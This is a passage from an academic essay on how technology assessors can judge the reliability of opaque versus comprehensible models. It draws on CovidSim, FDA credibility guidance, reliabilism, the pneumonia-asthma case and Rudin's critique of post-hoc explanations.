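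Steady answers are not enough, since a model that calls every patient healthy would pass all of these tests. Testers therefore also need changes that ought to alter the result. With simulations they often know what has to happen in an extreme case. Bernoulli's smallpox formula is an example. Letting $n$ grow without limit means that nobody catches the disease. The exponential term then becomes 1, and

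$$s = \frac{m\,\xi}{(m-1)+1} = \xi ,$$

so none of the survivors has had smallpox, as must be the case. The formula passes, although Bernoulli was wrong to assume the same risks at every age.

Passing a robustness test is evidence that a model is reliable only under the alterations the testers tried, at the strengths they tried. Artificial alterations may also differ from real ones. A face-matching program that works on artificially darkened photographs could still fail on a street at night, with rain and headlights.

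### Varying the parameters of CovidSim

When the exact values of a simulation's parameters are unknown, users can run it many times with different plausible values and see how widely the results vary. The aim is to find out how much the remaining uncertainty matters, rather than to tune the parameters.

A well-known case is CovidSim, an epidemic simulation from Imperial College London that follows simulated people through households, schools and workplaces. Its results, published in March 2020 as "Report 9", helped shift the British government towards suppressing COVID-19. In 2021, Edeling, Crommelin and colleagues published a study of how uncertainty in CovidSim's inputs affects its forecasts.

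The team first tried to reproduce Report 9 with the original code. It got exactly the same numbers in one cloud-computing environment but failed on a Linux machine. It used the newer, open-source version for most of the study.

CovidSim has 940 input parameters, many of which, such as those for vaccination, played no role in these forecasts. With advice from the Imperial group, the team picked 60 to examine and then narrowed these to 19. Testing every combination of just three values for each of the 19 would take over a billion runs. The team instead used a method that starts coarsely and adds runs only for the inputs that turn out to matter, which reduced the number to 3,000 for each of two scenarios.

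Both scenarios combined social distancing, school and university closures, isolation of suspected cases and household quarantine. In the stricter one, distancing and closures began when new intensive-care cases reached 60 a week and stopped when they fell to 15. In the looser one, the thresholds were 400 and 300.

To compare the spread of the results with the spread of the inputs, the team divided each standard deviation by the corresponding mean and took the ratio of the averages:

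$$\text{amplification} = \frac{\text{average of } \sigma/\mu \text{ over the results}}{\text{average of } \sigma/\mu \text{ over the inputs}} .$$

The inputs had an average relative spread of 0.195. The model amplified this uncertainty about threefold in the stricter scenario, where cumulative deaths had a relative spread of 0.610, and about twofold in the looser one, where the spread was 0.387.

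Multiplying eight independent inputs, each with a relative spread of 0.195, would also widen the spread about threefold, so a factor of three does not mean that the code is badly written. But when the spread widens this much, one run is a poor guide. For the stricter scenario, Report 9 gave 8,700 deaths. The current code gives about 9,500 with the standard settings, while the average over the team's runs was nearly double that. Some unlikely outcomes were five to six times as high as in Report 9.

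In the looser scenario, a minister shown the standard run would have expected 50,000 deaths after about 600 days. With other plausible inputs and the same measures, the model reached that number in under 200 days. A single run could also show intensive-care patient numbers staying below the number of beds even if there was a considerable chance of exceeding it. The team concluded that policymakers should see the whole distribution. Kaminski and colleagues report that the group behind Germany's intensive-care forecasts, which sent results to the health ministry every week, also had to work out whether and how to present scenarios.

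The main message of Imperial's Report 9 was that Britain would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous. It did not claim to predict the death count of the following months. A comparison between policies can hold even when the projected deaths vary widely between runs. Suppose deaths under policy A range from 10,000 to 40,000 across the runs, and policy B always halves them. The two ranges overlap, but B is better in every run. Assessors comparing policies should therefore use the same parameter values for all of them and report the differences in their results.

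This only helps with uncertainties that affect all the policies alike. In CovidSim, two of the three most influential inputs were about the measures themselves, namely how much distancing reduces contacts and how soon case isolation begins. The third, the time between infection and becoming infectious, mattered mainly at the start. Errors in the inputs about measures may favour one policy over another. The team compared two versions of a single strategy, so its results do not show whether Report 9's ranking of strategies holds.

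The distributions also did not cover what happened. Actual deaths in Britain were clearly higher than the forecasts for the stricter scenario, and the looser scenario fitted only somewhat better. In both, infections rose too slowly at first, probably because the epidemic began earlier than the modellers had assumed. The team varied 19 parameters but not the starting date or the equations, so the spread does not include structural error and is narrower than the true uncertainty.

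Researchers can do more runs if they train a fast model to imitate a slow simulation. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, point out that these surrogate models allow dense sampling but add uncertainty of their own. Surrogates also make it harder to see how an input produces a result, so the assessor gains a more thorough test but loses some comprehensibility.

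### When several models agree

Assessors can compare models with different equations to find out whether the choice of equations affects the result. This is one form of *robustness analysis*, which means checking whether several models or settings give the same result. It does not measure robustness, because ten models can give the same result and all fail in the new conditions. If one model's result differs from the rest, that model may be the one that keeps working.

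The ecologist Richard Levins made the classic case for robustness analysis in 1966, when he wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Every model simplifies, so any single result might be a product of the simplification. If models that simplify in different ways lead to the same result, it is less likely to be a product of their simplifications.

How much agreement among models should raise confidence in a prediction depends largely on whether the models are independent. Suppose five models all predict that a road toll will reduce traffic, and each gives the right answer to such questions 70 per cent of the time, whichever answer is true. For someone who starts at even odds, five independent predictions multiply the odds by $(0.7/0.3)^5 \approx 69$, which raises the probability to nearly 99 per cent. If the five models are copies of one program under different names,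 they count as one prediction, and the probability is only 70 per cent.

Real models usually fall somewhere in between. They may share code, or their builders may have tuned them to the same data or learned the same assumptions from the same textbooks. For numerical forecasts, the overlap can be expressed as a correlation $\rho$ between the models' errors. Averaging $N$ equally good models then reduces random error only as much as averaging

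$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$, twenty models are worth 1.9, and no number of further models would bring this above 2. An assessor can estimate $\rho$ from past errors. But a mistake that all the models share may not have affected past results at all, so the estimate can be far too low for new conditions.

Agreement with some of CovidSim's rival models would have been better evidence than agreement with others. CovaSim, for example, also simulates individual people, so both models could easily contain the same mistake about how people meet. A model without simulated individuals would be less likely to contain that mistake.

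In 2011, the philosopher Wendy Parker looked for conditions under which agreement among climate models would make a prediction likely to be true, or at least justify much more confidence in it. She concluded that the models of the time did not clearly meet these conditions. Their shared predictions could still be true. Scientists can have other reasons to believe a prediction, such as the physics of greenhouse gases, and then the agreement adds less than it seems to.

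Michael Weisberg, also a philosopher, defended a more modest use in 2006. He allowed the models to share a core on purpose while their builders vary everything else. If the result stays the same, it probably comes from the core. For instance, if many travel models assume that people dislike long journeys, and all predict that a faster railway will attract drivers, the prediction probably doesn't depend on the details of the road map. The assessor still needs a survey or other evidence from outside the models to find out whether people in the new conditions dislike long journeys.

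Disagreement between models is easier to interpret than agreement, because when two models give incompatible answers, at least one of them is wrong, however closely related they are. Comparing models is therefore better for finding problems than for ruling them out.

### Matching the evidence to the use

No model passes every test, so someone has to decide how much testing is enough. Engineers and drug regulators have a procedure for deciding this. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for simulations of medical devices. According to ASME's *Modeling and Simulation*, a model should be more credible the more people rely on it for a decision and the worse the consequences if that decision is wrong. V&V 40 ties credibility to a *context of use*, a statement of the model's exact role in answering a particular question. For example, a simulation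 may be credible enough to choose which of three heart-valve designs to test first, but not nearly credible enough to replace the test.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has adapted the idea to AI. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. A company first defines the question and the context of use. It then assesses the risk, which depends on the model's influence compared with other evidence and on the consequence of a wrong decision. Next, it plans how to establish the model's credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate.

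The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours. The company now wants to use a model to decide who can go home. No other evidence is used in the decision, so the model's influence is high. A mistake could leave someone at home with the reaction, so the consequence is also high, and so is the risk. For Drug B, an AI system checks from images whether vials contain the right amount. A wrong amount could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, so the model's influence is low and its risk is medium.

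The manufacturer of Drug B lowers the risk by relying less on the model rather than by improving it. Governments can sometimes do the same, for instance by trying a toll in one city before introducing it nationwide. But many of the questions that parliaments put to technology assessors have no equivalent of the sample from each batch, so the model's influence is high in the conditions where the tests are weakest.

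The FDA wants stricter performance criteria for riskier models, but the risk matrix does not specify how strict they should be, and the agency says that assessing the risk takes judgement. It treats opacity mainly as a reason to ask for documentation. Because it may be hard to understand how a model reaches its conclusions, companies may have to describe in detail how they developed it. This description helps a reviewer judge the development process, but does not explain why the model sent a particular participant home.

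The procedure transfers only partly to technology assessment. Pathmanathan (2024), in *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices*, notes that V&V 40 implicitly assumes well-controlled laboratory tests, planned in advance, for comparison with the simulation. Manufacturers can run such tests on a stent, but nobody can run them on a country's pension system. For AI, FDA has adopted only the standard's general concepts of question, context and risk, because ASME wrote it for physics-based models.

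FDA's guidance is non-binding, and in mid-2026 the agency's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described it as a draft. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that turnover among senior staff had made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain. The underlying idea is more settled, since the European Medicines Agency's drug committee adopted *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026) in January 2026 and FDA has issued the same text as final guidance. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the guideline also covers the context of use, the model's influence and the consequences of a wrong decision.

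Regulators' acceptance of a model in one case does not make it acceptable in others. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) describes an FDA database of alternatives to animal tests, in which the agency cautions that a method's use in an earlier review is not general approval. A parliament should be equally careful when a supplier says that another government already uses its model.

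### Changes nobody thought of

Someone has to choose the changes for each of these tests. Testers blur images because they have seen blurred images, and leave out hospitals because they suspect hospitals differ. Even a program that generates thousands of random alterations draws them from a range its author set. If a model passes a hundred tests, the assessor knows it copes with those hundred changes, but cannot calculate what share of the changes that could occur they represent.

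The simulations that missed the Antarctic ozone hole show how such a gap can go unnoticed. According to Kaminski and colleagues, the satellite data had not shown the hole either, so comparing the simulations with the data would have reassured modellers. Varying every parameter would not have produced a chemical reaction that the equations lacked. Assessors can extend the list of changes by asking people with different knowledge, such as nurses or atmospheric chemists, what might go wrong. They can also recommend monitoring a model in use, as the FDA does for models whose inputs may drift away from the training data. Monitoring can reveal a change that nobody listed, but only after people have begun to rely on the model.

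## The case for putting reliability first

Researchers can test an opaque model just as well as a readable one, whether they compare its hindcasts with past records, run it on data from a hospital left out of training, or give it blurred X-rays. Reliabilists build on this by arguing that a person may believe a model's result if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can follow that process.

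The idea comes from the theory of knowledge, where the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. He later compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine. When a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next cup is likely to be good too, which isn't so when a bad machine makes a good cup by luck.

### Computational reliabilism

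Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computers in *Grounds for trust* and called the result computational reliabilism. On their view, a belief based on a simulation's results is justified if the simulation is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They accept Humphreys's point that nobody can survey every step of a large computation. If justification required that, nobody could justifiably believe the results of any large simulation. So they look for evidence outside the computation.

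Durán and Formanek ask for more than Goldman, who required only that the process be reliable, not that the believer know it is. They also want researchers to give reasons for trusting the methods used to show that a simulation is reliable. Those reasons may need support in turn, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the series of reasons ends. Grunwald found the same regress in forecasts about forecasts. It does little harm in familiar conditions, because the reasons soon rest on something nobody seriously doubts, such as arithmetic, but in new conditions they may rest on the very assumption that is in doubt.

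*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and argues that a high test score is not enough to make a model reliable. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). Durán still calls it unreliable, because whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, which the network did not represent.

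He also argues that examining the network's inner workings would not have helped, because the functions that produced its answers cannot also justify them. This argument seems weak, since he concedes in a footnote that someone explaining the network could have objected that it ignored everything scientifically relevant, which is close to his own objection.

### Four grounds for calling a model reliable

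*Grounds for trust* lists four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable. One combines verifying the program with validating its results against measurements. Durán and Formanek consider this strong evidence because it rests on mathematics, but that is truer of verification than of validation, which also depends on what people have been able to measure.

Another is robustness analysis, which Durán and Formanek illustrate with a comparison by Marco Ajelli and colleagues of two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. One followed individual people and the other regional populations linked by travel. The epidemic peaked at almost the same time in both, and Durán and Formanek conclude that researchers are justified in believing this result. But both simulations had the same starting conditions. If these had been wrong, as the starting date probably was in CovidSim, both peaks could have shifted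 together.

Methods, like single models, have a history of successful and failed uses. Programmers keep the techniques that have worked and learn from disasters such as the Therac-25 accidents, in which a radiotherapy machine's poorly tested software gave patients radiation overdoses.

The last ground is expert knowledge. Experts choose a simulation's assumptions and know roughly what range its results should fall in. Durán and Formanek call this ground rather weak, because an expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic. They offer no way to measure how much each ground contributes.

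In his later work, Durán groups the evidence under technical performance, fit with scientific knowledge, and scrutiny by other people. In 2020, for example, a team used BenevolentAI, a system that searches medical data and research papers, to look for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19. It picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Other doctors warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against viruses. The team accepted limits on the drug's use, and laboratory tests later supported the choice. Durán counts this debate as part of what makes the system reliable. But a much worse system could have suggested the same drug, and the debate and tests would have been just as valuable. The episode supports trust in a procedure that includes later tests, but technology assessors often have to advise before such tests are possible.

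In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) want to extend the theory to the people who read the results. They discuss a rescue robot whose screen may show "door, 100%". A novice may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system will be more careful, so the same output can lead to reliable beliefs in one person and unreliable ones in another. Schmidt and Blatt also think the required rate of true beliefs rises with the moral stakes.

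Most users cannot judge a system's reliability for themselves. Schmidt and Blatt would leave this judgment to certifiers, independent bodies that test the system together with its users. The certifiers would need a description of the system's main parts, the design choices behind it and the problems its developers foresee. Reliabilism therefore still requires some transparency, but mostly for a few specialists. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) similarly places the burden of showing reliability on developers and authorities, on the grounds that the task is too technical for the people whom the decisions affect.

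### The argument from medicine

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made a well-known argument for this position using examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it works. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, though the reason it works is still uncertain. In both cases, they had good evidence that the drug helped.

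Comprehensible theories have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. This reasoning is easy to follow, but clinical trials showed it was wrong. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. But in one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancers and died more often than those who did not.

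London concludes that a general preference for simple models over more accurate ones is a "lethal prejudice". If an opaque model misses 5 cancers in every 100 and a readable one misses 8, using the readable model for 100,000 patients with cancer would mean 3,000 more missed cases. Anyone who insists on the readable model should be able to name a benefit that outweighs those missed cases.

London's argument is strong where theories are poor, as with mood disorders, and weaker where they are good. He contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where people understand the relevant causes well enough to calculate whether a bridge will stand. Technology assessment deals with both kinds of field, sometimes in one report. An assessor of electric cars can rely on well-tested physics for the battery but has no comparable theory of how buyers will behave.

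The argument also depends on the quality of the evidence. In a randomised trial, patients are assigned to the drug by chance, so a difference in outcomes is good evidence that the drug caused it. A model's score on stored X-rays is much weaker evidence. An opaque model that has done well in a randomised trial is in the same position as aspirin. One with only a test score is more like a drug at the start of its development, and about nine in ten of those are never approved. London asks for careful empirical testing, so he could accept this distinction. But few of a parliament's questions can be studied in a randomised trial.

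London adds that doctors often treat patients who differ from those in the trials, relying on judgements they cannot fully explain. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands more of a machine than of a doctor, but it does not show that either is reliable for such patients.

*What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) goes further and calls transparency redundant, arguing that people can manage the risks of machine learning without solving the problems that advocates of transparency want to solve first. This seems right for risks that someone can observe and limit, but it is less convincing when a problem goes unnoticed until it causes harm.

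### What people want interpretability for

Maya Krishnan, also a philosopher, questions the demand for interpretability itself. She argues that the term has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability for some other purpose, such as finding out whether a decision is justified or whether a model discriminates. Treating interpretability as the goal distracts them from other ways of finding these things out.

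For example, a regulator can test a lending model for discrimination by comparing its errors for two ethnic groups. Reading the model could be less useful, since a harmless-looking input such as a postcode may stand in for ethnic origin.

If comprehensibility is only a means, its value depends on which other means are available. The regulator can compare errors only after some borrowers have repaid their loans and others have failed to. Until then, the regulator can change one input at a time and watch how the answers change, but cannot tell which answers are wrong. Grote also starts from purposes in *The Allure of Simplicity*, and includes the need to make sure that a model generalises among the reasons opacity matters in medicine. In new conditions, making sure of this matters more, but some of the other ways of doing so are no longer available. Krishnan's argument is therefore a reason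 to ask, in each case, what an explanation would let people find out that they could not find out otherwise, rather than a general reason to put reliability first.

### The four grounds in a novel domain

Suppose a city has used an opaque traffic model for ten years with good results. The city now wants to know what will happen when driverless cars arrive. Unlike today's cars, these can travel empty, for example to avoid parking fees, and the model's data include no empty trips.

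Code verification carries over best to new conditions, since the program will solve the same equations as before, but only for the range of numbers that someone has checked. The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 37 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, recalls that its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked. The new rocket flew differently, and a figure for its horizontal speed exceeded 32,767, the largest number the program had reserved space for. Durán thinks that formal verification would have revealed the mistake, but it could have done so only if the engineers had used Ariane 5's speeds.

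Verification also leaves structural error untouched, such as the lack of any relation for empty trips.

The ten years of validation come from a city in which every car had a driver. According to *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026), even a perfect record leaves open whether a model has the right structure. The definition that Durán and Formanek quote says that validation should include extending the comparison between model and data to the conditions of intended use. For driverless cars, that extension is in question.

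As with Bernoulli's smallpox model, the intervention itself can mean that a model's earlier validation no longer applies. Durán discusses a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The ratings were accurate because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk of dying. If a hospital used the ratings to decide who needed intensive care, it would deny these patients the treatment that had made the ratings accurate.

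Robustness analysis still partly works, because the city can run several models of the new situation today. But the models could all leave out empty trips and give the same wrong answer.

A history of use survives to the extent that it already includes changes. Ten good years in one city count for little here. If modellers have used the same method successfully for new railways, road tolls and a fuel shortage, that is a record of coping with new conditions, though still not with this one. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, note that it is unclear when the evidence is diverse enough. Durán and Formanek themselves warn against moving a method that has worked in one domain to a completely different one. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which Durán considers only locally reliable, shows how such a move can go. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations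 matched those of local doctors. (The doctors may sometimes have been the ones who were wrong, so this is weaker evidence than a count of errors.)

Expert knowledge remains more useful when conditions change. A transport researcher can foresee empty trips without any data on them. But to use this insight, she has to know enough about what is in the model to find out whether it includes such trips. Otherwise she can only judge whether its results look plausible, and nobody knows very well what is plausible in new conditions.

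In new conditions, judgments of a model's reliability have to rest mostly on expert knowledge, the ground that Durán and Formanek rank lowest. They acknowledge this for climate science, where expert knowledge matters more than validation because data are scarce. This makes it hard to put reliability first in such cases without also asking how well the experts understand the model.

### Suspending trust

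Durán calls his rule for changed conditions conditional reliability. A face-recognition program that works on uncovered faces may fail when people wear surgical masks. Its users should then suspend their trust until people stop wearing masks or someone adapts the program to masks. They need not discard the program, just as nobody gives up trusting their eyes because of a foggy day.

This answers the objection that reliabilists would trust a good record anywhere. The rule works well for masks, because everyone can see them. It helps less with hidden changes, like the one that led to errors by the pneumonia model in Indiana. A parliament that has to vote on driverless cars this year also can't use a suspended model for guidance.

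*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) applies the theory to teams of people and machines and states the claim more cautiously. In its version, a reliable process gives people defeasible reasons to use its outputs, meaning reasons that other evidence can override. A change in conditions can be such evidence.

### Building a new record

The reliabilist's best reply is that understanding offers no guarantee in new conditions either. The surgeons understood their theory of breast cancer, and an assessor can understand every step of both survival curves without knowing which one describes the patients. Scorzato would object that nobody can plausibly assess a model's reliability without understanding its assumptions. But if understanding can fail too, the reliabilist can propose using the model carefully at first and building a new track record from the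 results.

How quickly such a record grows depends on the number of cases. Suppose a hospital wants to be confident that a model's error rate is below 1 per cent. If the true rate were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent cases would be $0.99^n$, which falls to 5 per cent when

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298 .$$

About 300 cases without an error are fairly good evidence that a model is reliable. A hospital that uses a model for 50 patients a day can collect that many cases in six days, plus the time it takes to learn the right diagnoses. A government that uses a model to choose a site for nuclear waste may have only one case in a generation.

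The longer outcomes take to arrive, the more harm is also done before the hospital can respond. Suppose the model's error rate rises from 1 to 5 per cent when a new group of patients arrives. At 50 patients a day, that means two extra errors a day. If doctors learn the right diagnosis after a week, then by the end of the second week they will have found about 17 errors among the first week's patients, instead of the usual 3 or 4. The hospital can then stop using the model after about 28 extra errors. If the right diagnosis emerges only after two years, the model will have made nearly 1,500 extra errors by the time the hospital has the same evidence.

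Monitored use works well when outcomes arrive soon and people can correct the errors. If a model only decides the order in which doctors read X-rays, a mistake means a delay for some patients, and the hospital can return to the old order the next day. Daily weather forecasts can likewise be checked within days. In such cases, an opaque model with a better record is usually the better choice, provided someone monitors the outcomes and has the authority to stop using it.

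Detecting errors quickly is not enough if the harm cannot be undone. A government that releases an insect that spreads by itself may learn within a year that the model was wrong but have no way of recalling the insects. Humphreys raised the related objection that a record shows how many errors there were but not how serious they were, so one very serious error can be reason enough to withdraw trust. Durán suggests running the program again to see whether the error was a random fault, but most programs give the same wrong answer to the same input, so a rerun will seldom show that it was. For systematic errors, he wants people to revise their reasons for trusting the program, which is sensible but comes too late for the people already harmed.

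Monitoring helps least when outcomes take decades. A coastal city building a sea wall for the conditions of 2080 cannot wait to see whether a model predicts them correctly. It can check the model's predictions for the first ten years and build in stages, raising the wall later if the sea rises faster than expected. This makes part of the decision reversible. But as with the survival curves, accurate predictions for the early years cannot show which model to trust for later ones.

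## The case for putting comprehensibility first

A city building a sea wall for 2080 cannot wait to see how well its model predicts conditions that year, but its engineers can ask whether the model's assumptions about melting ice will still hold then. To do that, they must be able to find out what the model assumes. People who put comprehensibility first think this matters more than a good record of past predictions. Their three separate reasons concern what anyone can know about a model's reliability, how to find and fix its faults, and what a government owes the people its decisions affect.

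### What an error estimate takes for granted

Scorzato holds that every estimate of error rests on assumptions no data can fully justify, and he asks how people choose those assumptions. On his account, anyone who estimates a model's reliability first picks a set of rival models that might also be right, then works out how much their predictions differ, given the data. Statistics helps with the calculation but cannot justify the choice of rival models.

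The two survival curves are a small example. An assessor who knows that a forecast comes from a Weibull curve can consider the log-logistic curve as an alternative, extend both, and report that an extra year of life costs between €27,000 and €60,000. Without considering the alternative, the assessor would have reported €60,000, with a margin of error that reflected only the size of the trial.

Scorzato says that researchers in established sciences mostly agree on which models are rivals. He proposes a rule that would explain this agreement. A model counts as a rival unless another model is at least as simple and at least as accurate, and better in at least one of these respects. He measures a model's simplicity by the length of the shortest full statement of its assumptions, including whatever connects them to things people can measure. He estimates that a typical scientific model, together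 with the background science it draws on, takes between 100 and 10,000 characters to state.

A deep neural network often has billions of adjustable numbers. Researchers do not know which details matter, so they cannot replace these numbers with a few rules about the training. D'Amour and colleagues found that copies differing only in their random seed can behave differently in new conditions. Scorzato therefore counts the starting values and the training data among the network's assumptions.

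Nobody can review a list of that length, or decide which of the network's countless slight variations belong among the rivals. The set of rivals becomes larger and vaguer, so the margin of error should be wider and is itself less certain. Scorzato therefore calls interpretability a precondition for a plausible assessment of reliability. Training fifty copies of the network and measuring how much they differ would help only a little, because all fifty share the same design and training data, and their spread doesn't measure errors caused by either.

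In familiar conditions users can avoid most of this trouble, because a held-out test estimates the error without a list of assumptions, provided that future cases come from the same source. Without test data, users cannot narrow the set of rivals, and the estimate depends entirely on someone's judgement about which assumptions will still hold. Scorzato also notes that scientists usually state the limits of a traditional model in terms of things they can measure. An engineer with a formula for water between 0 and 100 degrees can see that a case at 130 degrees falls outside that range, and can withhold the prediction. Developers almost never state such limits for a deep network, because they only partly understand which features it uses.

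This argument is about what people can justifiably claim for a model. It doesn't show that opaque models fail more often, and Scorzato says that complexity is no reason to dismiss deep networks, since usually no simpler model handles the same problems. He also doesn't object to an opaque model if someone checks its results independently, as when a laboratory tests drugs that a program suggests.

The weak point of Scorzato's argument is that it uses simplicity as a stand-in for the soundness of the assumptions, which he thinks nobody can assess directly. But a short list of assumptions does not by itself help an assessor much. The epidemic model with two unknown numbers was useful because doctors could find out separately how long patients stay infectious. An equally short formula whose constant corresponds to nothing outside the model would leave the assessor with nothing to check.

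### The asthma patients

The best-known case of people finding a fault by reading a model involves the neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes it in full. In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. The researchers also tried a program that learns if-then rules, which was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. According to one of them, asthma lowered the risk of death. The rule reflected the intensive care that patients with asthma had received.

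Nobody had seen this rule in the network, but the researchers inferred that the network must have learned it too, since it was trained on the same kind of data. They knew several ways to remove the rule, such as retraining the network without the asthma patients, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what other false rules it contained. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received especially intensive care and so appear to be safe. The project instead chose logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient. That model had learned the same false rule, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

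AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk on the case, reports that the network was accurate on test data. The test could not have revealed the fault, because the test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care. Since these patients did die less often, correcting the fault would have lowered the score, and a team that kept the best-scoring version would have kept the dangerous one.

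Caruana and colleagues later returned to data on 14,199 of these patients with a more flexible model that people can still read. It calculates the probability of death, $p$, from 46 features of the patient, $x_1$ to $x_{46}$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve for one feature that a doctor can view on a screen. The last sum covers only ten pairs of features. A fever above 41.5°C adds about 1 to the total, which raises a risk of 10 per cent to about 23 per cent. The asthma term was negative again, and the researchers could set it to zero or redraw it. They also noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk. The original project had missed both, and the researchers suspect the same cause. The curve for heart rate also looked odd, and the data turned out to contain no rates between 40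 and 120. Apparently staff had recorded all normal rates as zero.

A doctor can check all 56 terms of the readable model without knowing in advance what fault to look for. A reliabilist could answer that testers can find faults like the asthma one in an opaque model too, by switching the asthma entry from no to yes and watching the predicted risk fall, and that they could try all 46 features in a day. But a fault may also lie in a combination of features, and 46 features form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 triples. The readable model's advantage shrinks as models grow. Caruana and colleagues also built a hospital readmission model with over 4,000 terms, for which they show only the six most important terms for each of three patients.

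The researchers needed medical knowledge as well as a readable model to recognise that the asthma rule was dangerous. Doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia worse, but in new conditions there may be nobody with such knowledge. Readers also need to know what the model is for. Caruana (2022) pointed out in a lecture that the same pneumonia model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before a hospital uses it to decide on treatment.

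### Repairing what people can read

Rudin (2018) draws on experiences like these in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* to argue that developers should build models for high-stakes decisions that people can read from the start, such as a short list of rules or a points score. One of her examples is a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, with data that included accounts for cables from the 1890s. The performance of different algorithms on the same data differed by at most 1 per cent. The team made larger gains by reading the results, finding errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and then reprocessing it.

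During the Californian wildfires of 2018, by contrast, Google showed air-quality ratings from the company BreezoMeter, whose model rated the air as good while people were finding ash on their cars. The model was proprietary, and Rudin expects that outsiders will never learn what went wrong.

Rudin mostly denies that comprehensibility and accuracy conflict, so her argument supports putting comprehensibility first less directly than it seems to. She thinks readable models are usually about as accurate as opaque ones, and the stricter of her two proposed legal rules would ban an opaque model only where a readable one performs equally well. Neither point helps an assessor whose opaque model has a clearly better record than the readable alternative.

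Someone who wants to put comprehensibility first in that case has to claim that faster repair makes up for the additional errors. A made-up example shows what this requires. A hospital sees 1,000 cancer patients a month. The opaque model misses 5 cancers in every 100 and the readable one misses 8, so over a year they miss 600 and 960. New conditions might expose a hidden fault that makes either model miss 10 more in every 100. If doctors find and mend it within a month in the readable model, but it persists all year in the opaque one, the totals are 1,060 and 1,800. With a probability $q$ that there is such a fault, the readable model is expected to miss fewer cancers if

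$$960 + 100q < 600 + 1200q ,$$

which means if $q$ is above about one third. But if the hospital would notice and mend the opaque model's fault within four months, its expected total is only $600 + 400q$, and the readable model is worse whatever the value of $q$. So the argument is strongest where faults are likely and would otherwise stay hidden for a long time. That is a fair description of many questions in technology assessment, and a poor one of a hospital that learns the right diagnoses within a week.

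### Explanations added afterwards

Rudin objects to keeping an opaque model and adding a second program to explain it, which many developers hope will let them avoid the choice. One reason is that an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it, so a simpler explanation must differ from the model somewhere. If the two agree in 90 per cent of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and users can't tell which cases those are.

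An explanation can also match a model's answers but misdescribe how the model reaches them. US courts use a proprietary score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin thinks it may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal record, though this does not settle whether the scores are fair. A saliency map, a common form of explanation for image models, highlights the parts of a picture that influenced the answer. Rudin shows that, for one photograph of a dog, the map for the answer "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

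Schuster and Boge set out in 2025 what explanations would have to achieve before anyone could trust them. A method should explain similar cases similarly and clearly different cases differently, and several methods with the same aim should agree with one another. They write the requirement about similar cases as

$$d'(z_i,z_j) < \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; d\big(X(z_i),X(z_j)\big) < \delta ,$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are two inputs, each with the model's answer, $X$ is the explanation of each, and $d'$ and $d$ measure how far apart the cases and the explanations are. Two nearly identical X-rays with the same predicted diagnosis, for example, should receive nearly the same explanation.

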